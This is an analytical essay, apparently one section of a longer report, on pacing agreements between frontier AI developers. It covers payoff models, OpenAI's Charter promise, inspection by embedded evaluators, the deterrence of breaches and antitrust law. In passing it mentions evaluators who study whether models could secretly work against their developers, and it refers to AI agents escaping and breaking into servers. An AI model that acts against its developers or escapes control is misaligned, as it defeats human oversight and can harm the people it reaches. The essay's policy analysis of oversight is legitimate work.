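Paying the losers may also attract more developers. Anyone who qualified as a loser could claim part of the prize, so a company with little chance of winning might buy chips just to qualify. Each additional developer increases the total share the winner must give up. In the three-developer version of the small model, the winner has to give up about 35 percent of the prize, split equally between the other two, to remove the incentive to speed up alone.

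The signatories could fix the list of recipients on the day they sign. That removes the reward for entering late, but a developer that enters later has no share to lose by racing. Admitting newcomers only if they accept limits on their pace seems better, although existing members would each have to give up part of their share.

The timing of the agreement also matters. While two developers think they are equally likely to win, neither expects to lose anything on average by promising to share. But a developer with an 80 percent chance of winning even when both hold back would expect to lose about 12 points by promising a 21 percent share. It might still sign to prevent a race, but far less eagerly.

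### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI says it is concerned about late-stage AGI development becoming a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does.

In the small model, this could be powerful because a developer without a rival gets 90 points by going slowly and 70 by hurrying, so it would slow down even without promising to. The developer that steps aside gets −5, because it wins nothing and still faces a 5 percent danger. That is 10 points less than it would get in an even race, and a share of about 11 percent of the prize would make up the difference. A laggard with only a 20 percent chance of winning would get −16 from racing, so it should step aside even without a share.

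These figures hold only if there are two developers. Google and xAI would still be racing if OpenAI stopped competing with Anthropic. The promise might also start an earlier race to become the project that receives help, though developers would at least have to look safe to qualify.

The Charter says a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements. It doesn't specify who decides whether a competitor is close enough to success and careful enough. OpenAI would presumably decide for itself, and few companies would judge a competitor generously on either point.

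It is also unclear what assistance would involve. OpenAI could lend staff or computing power, hand over its research or merge with the other project. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, describes the promise as a "merge and assist" clause under which OpenAI would donate its resources to the rival. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, made keeping the clause his top safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. As the deal was closing, he found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled, in a passage reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. The Charter doesn't mention merging, so a veto over mergers would not have ruled out other kinds of help.

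OpenAI has not withdrawn the promise to step aside in its Charter. The promise was still on the company's website on 24 June. But *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April, leaves it out and says only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before proceeding. According to OpenAI's policy agenda of June 2026, these principles now guide its work. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (Desmarais, 2026) therefore overstates the change when it reports that OpenAI will no longer step aside.

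OpenAI's recent statements also conflict with the Charter's promise, which would leave fewer companies competing. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, argues that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Amodei has also moved away from the idea of assisting a rival. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists measures from his November proposal, and none of them requires this.

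No public report shows that OpenAI has ever invoked the promise. It might have had occasion to in the first half of 2026, when Anthropic, by Amodei's account, had a lead of several months. Whether that lead met the Charter's condition depends on how close AGI was, and OpenAI has less reason than before to settle that question. Under an earlier agreement, Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived, but that clause appeared to end on 27 April (Willison, 2026). In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI was already here. If OpenAI adopted his view and considered its own model the first AGI, the promise could never take effect, because no rival could reach AGI before OpenAI.

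## Promises to disclose and be inspected, and what follows a breach

Before OpenAI could step aside for a rival, it would have to know how close the rival was to AGI and how careful it was. Developers keep most of that secret. A disclosure promise can open three kinds of information to rivals or inspectors, with different effects on racing:

- How dangerous a developer's models are. This changes what everyone expects to lose by racing.
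- How far ahead the developer is. This can calm its rivals or alarm them.
- Whether it is keeping its promises. Rivals that can see this have more reason to keep theirs.

### Evidence of danger

In the small model, speeding up alone stops being worthwhile once the chance of disaster with one fast developer passes about 21 percent. Suppose developers know only that this chance is either 5 or 25 percent, and think the two equally likely. They act as if it were 15 percent, and race. If they share test results that reveal the true figure, they still race if it is 5 percent, but if it is 25 percent the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, in which both can hold back.

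Reassuring results can do harm, though. If the risk is either 15 or 30 percent, developers that don't know which is true act as if it were 22.5 percent, and may hold back if they trust each other. Results that point to 15 percent would tempt them again to stop holding back, and each would end up with 5 points instead of 42.5.

The evidence also has to reach both sides. If one developer learns that the chance is 25 percent while its rival still believes it is 15, the developer will expect the rival to speed up. Against a fast rival, it gets 5 points by racing and −10 by holding back, so it races too. It would do better to share what it knows, but the rival may suspect a trick to slow it down. An outside tester would be easier to believe.

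Testers can't yet measure danger precisely enough to tell developers which game they are in. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research warns that results may reveal little about how a model behaves outside test settings. Anka Reuel of Stanford adds that evaluations become less accurate as systems grow more complex. Incidents may persuade developers more than tests do, as the attack on Hugging Face helped persuade Amodei.

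### When it is dangerous to know who is ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes the best-known argument against disclosure. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winning team's safety level is the probability that its AI succeeds rather than causing a disaster.

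A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. At µ = 2, the gap in skill between two teams can be up to twice what a team gains by abandoning all precautions.

Suppose everyone's capability is public and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, so its chance of success would be at most s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e (or complete safety, if Δ is larger than e). At e = 0.5, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent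 chance of disaster. With a lead of only 0.1, the chance is 80 percent.

Secrecy changes who cuts corners. When each team knows only its own capability, a strong team can afford to be careful because it is probably in front. Weak teams take the risks, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. And if teams don't even know their own capability, nobody ever finds out that the race is close. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

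| Enmity and importance of skill | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is always at least as safe as the alternatives. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that developers were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today's developers know a lot about their own models, so their choice is between secrecy and disclosure. When enmity (e) is 1, secrecy is never more dangerous than disclosure. With less enmity, disclosure is safer when skipping precautions brings a large advantage.

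In the small model, losing (0 points) is halfway between a disaster (−100) and winning (100), so e is 0.5. With two teams and this e, disclosure is safer until µ reaches about 1.7. Nobody has measured µ for frontier AI, so the model can't show which policy is better today.

The 2013 result also describes a single contest in which nobody makes promises. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can hinder the trust that an agreement needs. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, hidden capabilities also make pacing harder to sustain. The 2013 result is therefore mainly a warning against publishing who is ahead when nobody has agreed to slow down. An inspector could avoid much of that danger by confirming that a developer is within an agreed limit without revealing by how much.

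### A published measure of one developer's speed

In November 2026 METR published an unusually direct measure of a frontier developer's pace, after its staff had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The models behind the latest gains were unreleased, so rivals could not have measured them from outside. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research.

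METR found that Anthropic's public risk report, from August, had on the whole understated the acceleration. But in the public version of METR's report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that explaining the speedup risked "handing out a road map for others to go faster".

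Rivals therefore learned how fast Anthropic was moving but not its methods. The news could push them to hurry, as happens in the 2013 model when developers learn that a race is close. It could also strengthen the case for slowing down together, since faster progress leaves less time for safety work. No public evidence shows which effect was stronger.

### Catching a breach and punishing it

For a promise to hold back, what matters is whether rivals would notice a breach and what they could do about it. A developer gains 10.5 points by speeding up alone, so a penalty deters it only if

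chance of detection × penalty > 10.5.

At a chance of 0.5 the penalty has to exceed 21 points, and at 0.2 it has to exceed 52.5.

Inspectors can also wrongly accuse an honest developer. A penalty deters only to the extent that a breach makes punishment more likely, because a developer that expects punishment either way may as well speed up. If inspectors catch half of all breaches but also wrongly accuse one honest developer in ten, the penalty has to exceed about 26 points to deter a breach, and at that level honest developers lose 2.6 points on average.

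If the penalty applies only to a developer that speeds up while its rival holds back, each developer still needs some confidence that its rival will hold back. If it applies to any developer that speeds up, an expected loss above 10.5 points makes holding back the better choice whatever the rival does. But this broader rule would also punish a developer for speeding up in response to a breach, and that response is often the only enforcement available.

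Delay weakens deterrence even when detection is certain. In the repeated game, a developer that gives the next generation of models a weight of w keeps its promise if w is at least 0.22, provided that its rival notices a breach within one generation. If the rival needs n generations to notice, the cheat collects an extra 10.5 points in each of them before the race begins. The condition becomes

wⁿ ≥ 0.22.

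A developer that speeds up alone may also gain a lead its rival can never close. If the chance of this is k in each generation, and a permanent lead is worth 53 points a generation, as before, then restraint requires (w × (1 − k))ⁿ to be at least 0.22.

| Generations before a rival notices | Smallest w if no lead is permanent | Largest k at which any patience is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
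| 2 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

If new generations of AI models arrive within weeks of one another, as David Robinson said in October, an inspector who reports twice a year could easily be four generations behind.

### Promises that developers may refuse to make

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares agreements, under which only signatories can be punished, with laws, under which everyone can be.

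In their model, pairs of developers race over many rounds for a large prize. Following safety precautions costs a developer something in every round, while skipping them is free and makes it faster. A developer that wins by skipping them loses everything with probability r. Before the race, the two can promise each other to be safe. The researchers simulated a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. There are five:

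| Strategy | Promises to be safe? | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Honest enforcer | Yes | Keeps the promise and punishes a partner that breaks it |
| Honest bystander | Yes | Keeps the promise but punishes nobody |
| Cheat | Yes | Skips precautions anyway |
| Open risk-taker | No | Skips precautions |
| Independent | No | Follows precautions anyway |

Enforcers and bystanders skip safety precautions if their partner refuses to promise, so a developer that openly takes risks can't exploit them. Punishment slows down a developer that breaks its promise, and it also slows down the partner if the partner carries it out.

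When skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the results depend on r as follows:

- Below about 0.33, both developers do better if both skip precautions, because the extra speed outweighs the risk. Open risk-takers become the most common.
- Between about 0.33 and 0.78, both would do better if both were safe, but without punishment unsafe behaviour spreads. Promises help most here. Enforcers dominate the lower part of this range, and independents the upper part.
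- Above about 0.78, developers choose to be safe without any agreement.

Commitments raise safety in the middle range if punishment hurts a developer that breaks its commitment much more than it hurts the enforcer. If punishment slows both equally, some developers still cheat. The results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing.

Punishing everyone who skips precautions, whether or not they promised to take them, does harm when r is low, because developers become too careful and both lose benefits they would have enjoyed. Han and colleagues prefer voluntary commitments partly because regulators may not know how large r is.

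That argument doesn't carry over well to catastrophic risk. In the model, a one-in-three chance of disaster counts as low because the risk-taker loses only its own winnings. If a disaster also hurt rivals and the public, developers would have to be careful at much lower probabilities of disaster, and blanket rules would do less harm. The model also leaves out undetected breaches. If a partner noticed only half of them, punishment would be weaker on average and would improve safety less in the middle range.

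### What inspectors can see today

In September 2026, Amodei promised outside evaluators employee-like access, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. This access was to include offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

On 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the job includes verifying that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. A promise between rivals would need this kind of check. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments.

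OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes these as a pilot. The table shows the main arrangements at the two companies.

| Developer | Evaluator | Assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Accenture | Tests models and safeguards, and checks safety commitments |
| Anthropic | METR | Assesses risks with employee-like access |
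| OpenAI | METR | Looks for misbehaviour in the largest RL run, and tests monitoring |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Studies whether models could secretly work against their developers |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Reviews internal tests for deception and similar behaviour |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analyses models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

None of the four assignments at OpenAI is to check how fast the company is scaling, and the access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the access is not "employee-like". Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. It can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and can request redactions, though the oversight committee of OpenAI's foundation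 will receive the full report.

Apollo's six-person team has four months. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. The evaluators also can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

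These limits lower the chance of detection, and so does a shortage of time. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent only six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment".

Employees who feel free to talk could point inspectors to breaches that the records don't show. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

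Evaluators can also have reasons to be lenient. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR and Transluce take no payment from the developers, though they use computing power the developers provide.

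Computing-power records are the most obvious evidence of whether a developer has kept a promise about pace. They can show when a training run began, how many chips it used and how the company divided its chips between capability and safety research. METR saw enough at Anthropic to be confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, so a cap on that growth would not have prevented it. An inspector would also have to look at test scores for unreleased models, as METR did.

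If Anthropic allowed it, METR's embedded team could presumably already tell OpenAI and Google whether Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model until January. METR also works at OpenAI, so it could in principle report on OpenAI to Anthropic. This would come close to the shared auditor that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023.

Developers worry that a shared inspector would carry secrets to their rivals. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they have discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A ban would prevent some leaks, but if it applied to whole evaluation organisations, it would also rule out a shared auditor.

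Outsiders might also steal secrets from the inspectors. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers did not access any sensitive information.

Redactions are more acceptable if someone trustworthy has read the redacted text. In a March review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) read the unredacted version and judged, among other things, whether it agreed with the stated reasons for the redactions. A rival would still have to trust METR, but would not have to rely on Anthropic's word alone.

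### What a breach would cost

Altman's promise of employee-like access is a small test of what happens when a company seems to fall short. So far OpenAI has faced little beyond criticism. The promise had no deadline, so OpenAI can say it is still working to keep it.

Damage to its reputation may lose a company staff, customers or the goodwill of regulators, but nobody can predict whether those losses would add up to 10.5 points. A company expelled from an industry body loses only what membership is worth. Losing shared benefits, such as protection against attack or a part of the prize, can be a much larger loss, if the other members are willing to withhold them.

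Contract damages look like a stronger deterrent in theory. A developer that speeds up alone lowers its rival's expected payoff from 42.5 points to 2. If it had to compensate the rival for those 40.5 points, a 26 percent chance of having to pay would be enough to deter it. But courts are slow. If payment came four generations later and w were 0.8, the damages would amount to only about 16.6 points when discounted to the time of the breach, and deterrence would require a 63 percent chance of having to pay. The rival would also have to prove what its lost chance of winning was worth.

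The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might accuse a company of deception if the company said it was holding back a model while secretly training it, and the claim mattered to its customers. A company that publicly drops a promise before breaking it, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, is much harder to accuse of deception. The law also protects customers rather than rivals, so a competitor could complain but could not make the FTC act.

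The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It first obtains an order, then seeks large penalties if the company violates that order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 over charges that it had violated a 2012 privacy order. This process takes years, and developers release many generations of AI models in that time. The agency has opened an industry-wide investigation of AI developers but has not announced that any of them broke a safety promise.

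States can sue as well. California has sued OpenAI over its incidents, accusing the company of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety", according to ITPro. If California wins, the case could make rushing more expensive for every developer, including those that have made no promises.

Developers could avoid some of the delay by depositing money with a third party when they sign, and forfeiting it if an agreed inspector finds a breach. With a 0.5 chance of detection, each deposit would have to exceed 21 points, or about a fifth of the prize. That would be a lot of money for a company to lock up while also paying for chips.

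## Which promises competition law lets rivals make

Damages and deposits deter a breach only if a court will uphold the agreement that sets them, and courts generally refuse to enforce a contract that breaks competition law. Developers that sign such a contract could also owe their customers large sums. Courts are suspicious of rivals that agree to produce less, because rivals usually do this to raise prices. Developers that promise one another to slow down are also agreeing to produce less, at least for a while.

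### The rule in America and Europe

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition (or "antitrust") law, forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts read this as banning only unreasonable restraints. As Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. A few kinds of agreement, including those to fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering the reasons behind them.

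If two bakeries agree to share a delivery van, a court would judge the agreement by its effects, but if they agree that neither will bake more than 200 loaves a day, the court would find the agreement illegal whatever their reasons. A bakery that decides on its own to bake less does not violate Section 1, even if it hopes its competitor will follow, because Section 1 applies only to agreements.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition by their purpose or effect. Its examples include agreements to limit "technical development", which fairly describes a promise between AI developers to slow their work. An agreement can be exempt if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and does not eliminate it.

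In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler paid no fine because it had reported the agreement. Authorities in Europe and America offer leniency to the first member that reports a secret cartel, so that each member fears another will report it first. In terms of the small model, leniency deliberately raises the temptation to break the agreement. It would matter less for a public agreement between AI developers, because there would be no secret to report.

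### Sorting the promises by legal risk

The promise that carries the least legal risk for rivals is to share technical information about threats. In a 2014 policy statement, the Department of Justice and the FTC, which enforce American competition law, said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to Mondaq, the statement covered information such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans.

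Congress went further a year later with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. Under the act, exchanging such information for cybersecurity purposes "shall not be considered a violation of any provision of antitrust laws" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). That wording would probably cover a warning that AI agents had escaped and were breaking into servers, but it is a worse fit for a warning that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon.

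The other promises have safer and riskier forms too:

| Kind of promise | Lower legal risk | Higher legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Vulnerabilities, incident reports, threat signatures | Training budgets, release dates, unreleased capabilities |
| Response | Warnings and technical help | A joint refusal to deal with a suspected attacker |
| Non-interference | No sabotage or theft | No hiring of one another's staff |
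| Sharing the gains | A company's own pledge to charity | Paying a rival to stop its research |
| Pace | A company's own decision to slow down | A joint limit on training, or an agreed release date |

In 2010 the US Justice Department used competition law to make Google, Apple and four other companies end agreements not to approach one another's employees. Engineers might have earned more without those agreements. In 2015 a court approved a $415 million settlement between four of the companies and their workers.

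Makers of brand-name drugs have paid rivals to delay selling cheaper copies. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that such payments can break antitrust law, though courts must weigh them under the rule of reason. Stafford and Trager's technology bargain, in which the leader shares discoveries and the laggard gives up research, would resemble these deals if two companies made it. Their model is about states, which don't face this antitrust problem.

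Felstead finds a related difficulty in OpenAI's promise to stop competing with and start assisting a careful rival that is close to AGI. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the rival would presumably have to consent to the assistance. The two would then have an agreement under which one of them produces less.

In nearly every row of the table, the legally safer form also slows developers less. Alerts barely lower the temptation in the small model, and a pledge to charity does less than an equal payment to the rival. A developer that slows down on its own mostly helps its rival win. A joint limit would leave both better off but is the most likely to be illegal.

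Disclosure raises the same problem. To check one another's promises about pace, rivals need figures such as training dates and chip counts, which are the kind of plans that the 2014 statement did not cover. An independent inspector could check those figures without showing them to the other developers, but that would not make the limit on pace any more lawful.

### Coordinated pausing under the Sherman Act

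Alaga and Schuett propose that when one model fails a danger test, all developers stop work on similar models. Their scheme has four versions, which carry different legal risks. Felstead sees little risk if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, because there is no agreement. But if the developers sign a contract to pause together, a court could treat it as a plain limit on output and strike it down without considering safety.

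The version with a shared auditor is easier to defend, since each developer signs only with the auditor. But one company's failed test would still stop another company's work, so together the separate contracts would work much like an agreement between rivals. When a statute requires the pause, the problem largely disappears, because each company is obeying the law rather than an agreement with its rivals.

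The features that make a pause reliable are also the evidence a plaintiff would need. A written commitment shows that the developers made an agreement, a duty to notify rivals shows how they coordinated, and penalties show that they intended the agreement to be binding. Developers could reduce their legal risk by keeping a promise vague and unenforceable, but then nobody would have much reason to rely on it.

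Courts might not accept safety as a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court reasoned that Congress had decided that competition produces better results, so a court could not accept the argument that competition was too dangerous in one industry.

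AI developers could argue that their case differs from the engineers'. The engineers' customers could have paid more for a more careful engineer, whereas a person harmed by an AI disaster may never have been anyone's customer. Felstead thinks a court might therefore be more lenient towards a monitored pause triggered by a failed test. But he points out that a company's lawyers have to advise it before any court has decided, and that the company could face years of litigation even if it eventually won.

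### The dispute over a waiver

When Dario Amodei called for developers to pace frontier AI development in September 2026, he wanted the American government to mediate their discussions "or at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need "to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

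Altman and Amodei disagree less than it seems. Altman committed that day only to admitting outside evaluators, which each company can do by itself. Amodei also wanted a common limit on the rate of progress, which needs much more legal protection. The waiver he asked for arguably would not be enough, because it would cover conversations between companies but not a limit that came out of them.

By early October the request had grown. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

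Current and former enforcers from both parties were sceptical. Mondaq collects their statements:

- Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told an audience in Washington that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would keep competitors out.
- Lina Khan, his predecessor under President Biden, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous products and that AI has no exemption from them.
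- Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that the existing rules leave room for safety work. Any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting", he said.
- Jonathan Kanter, who held that post under Biden, argued that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that genuine collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it.

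None of the four said in these remarks that rivals could lawfully agree to limit their pace. Their assurances are about "safety", and they are most convincing for threat data and shared testing, which were already the easier cases to defend. Mondaq makes about the same distinction and warns that discussions of training investment, release timing and the pace of innovation come closer to what the law forbids.

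Woodward also cited the 2014 statement on cyber threats as a precedent. The Justice Department is reportedly considering new guidance on AI safety. It had already opened a public inquiry with the FTC into general guidelines for collaboration between competitors, and several submissions asked the agencies to protect safety work by AI labs.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (called SpaceXAI since its merger with SpaceX) in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers throughout the country. Their complaint alleges that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, and that they did so mostly on 12 September, when Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei. They argue that a slowdown makes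 a subscription worth less.

The plaintiffs don't claim that AI is safe. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said it "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies controlled safety. The complaint argues that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in the engineers' case. The plaintiffs accept that one company may slow down for safety's sake, and object only to substituting "collective restraint for individual accountability", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

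The plaintiffs will probably find it hardest to prove that there was an agreement. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest one, and that rivals behaving alike is not enough. Musk said in his reply that research was unlikely to slow. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that the complaint also cites the open letter of July as a sign of earlier talks. But employees signed that letter, not the companies. Anthropic and Google both released major models before the end of September.

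The subscribers would also have to show what they lost, which means estimating how good the models would have become without the alleged deal. If they could, the damages might be large, because a successful plaintiff in an American antitrust case receives three times the loss. Suppose a slowdown makes each of 50 million subscriptions worth $1 a month less. The subscribers would lose $600 million in a year, which the court would triple to $1.8 billion, and any one defendant could be liable for the whole amount.

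The rulings reported so far concern procedure. xAI tried to separate itself from the case and to invoke arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed both in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to separate xAI's part of the case (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). Nobody has reported a ruling on whether the companies made an agreement or whether it would have been illegal.

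In the same month, four non-profit groups sued for the opposite reason. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that they want a California judge to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI from developing or deploying new models. Their claim relies on California's unfair competition law, which also covers business practices that endanger the public. If they won, all five companies would have to stop at once, and the pause would raise no antitrust question because a court would have ordered it.

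### The case against an exemption, and the case for one

Ferguson's worry about moats applies if newcomers have to obey the same rules as the leading companies. A slowdown by the leaders alone ought to help newcomers catch up. But an incumbent with thousands of staff can afford audits, secure buildings and a long wait before each release, and a small company may not be able to. If incumbents may write the rules together without fear of a lawsuit, they can choose ones that suit them.

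Companies have used safety standards to shut out a competitor before. In the early 1980s, American makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote against allowing plastic conduit in buildings. A maker of plastic conduit sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the steel companies could be liable under antitrust law.

Incumbents might also like a slowdown for commercial reasons, because they could sell their current AI models for longer and spend less on chips. In the small model, each developer gains 37.5 points when both hold back instead of racing, entirely because a disaster becomes less likely. A real agreement would also save the companies money, so an official who read it could not easily tell whether the lower risk or the savings had persuaded them to sign. It would be a good sign if the pause ended once the danger was fixed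 and the companies spent the savings on safety.

On the other side, Felstead argues that uncertainty alone prevents useful cooperation, because a cautious company may avoid even a lawful project if it can't be sure that enforcers will consider it lawful. He gives the example of a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already on sale. He suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason, but the companies also had an obvious commercial reason to hide unreleased models from each other.

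There is little evidence that fear of the law deters safety work. The working meetings between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and the information sharing at the Frontier Model Forum both began without an exemption from competition law. A company that does not want to slow down may also blame the law. The law plausibly does deter a joint limit, and the small model suggests that even a modest legal risk could matter.

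In the assurance game, a developer holds back if it is at least two-thirds confident that its rival will. If a developer that keeps to the agreement expects to lose 5 points to lawsuits, while one that abandons it and races avoids them, the confidence needed rises to 89 percent. If the expected loss exceeds 7.5 points, a developer races even when it is certain that its rival will hold back.

Legal costs matter much less if a developer incurs them by signing, whatever it does afterwards. They then don't affect its choice between racing and holding back, and a loss of 5 points is small compared with the 37.5 points the agreement is worth. The law is therefore most damaging to agreements that rely on trust and that members can quietly leave.

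### Four remedies

The proposals differ in whom they protect a developer from and in whether they could cover a joint limit on pace.

| Remedy | Who acts | Protection from private lawsuits | Could it cover a joint limit on pace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Justice Department | None | Possibly, for one specific plan |
| General guidance | Justice Department and FTC | None, though it may persuade a judge | Possibly, if it promises to weigh the effects |
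| Statutory safe harbour | Congress | As much as the statute gives | Only if the statute allows it |
| Legal limit on pace | Congress, or a regulator it empowers | Nearly complete for developers that obey | It replaces one |

Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue over it. The department answers in a business review letter, which AI developers could request now. The review can take months, though in 2020 the department aimed to answer requests concerning Covid-19 within seven days. The letter gives only the department's present intentions about the plan described, so developers that later changed what would trigger a pause might have to ask again.

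New guidance would apply to all developers. The old guidelines on collaboration between competitors set out "safety zones" for projects unlikely to harm competition, but the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department withdrew them in December 2024. Ferguson voted against the withdrawal, so he may support guidance even though he dislikes exemptions. Felstead would like new guidelines to specify when enforcers would weigh the effects of an agreement to pause instead of treating it as automatically illegal.

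Neither a letter nor guidance stops customers or state attorneys general from suing, and neither does a friendly administration. In a 1940 case, oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and approved their joint scheme to prop up petrol prices. The Supreme Court answered that such approval gave no immunity, because only Congress could grant it. The signatories of the White House Accord, who promised to meet regularly, therefore can't rely on the president's approval if they agree on a pace of development when they meet. The narrow waiver Amodei wanted would have the same weakness if it came from the executive alone.

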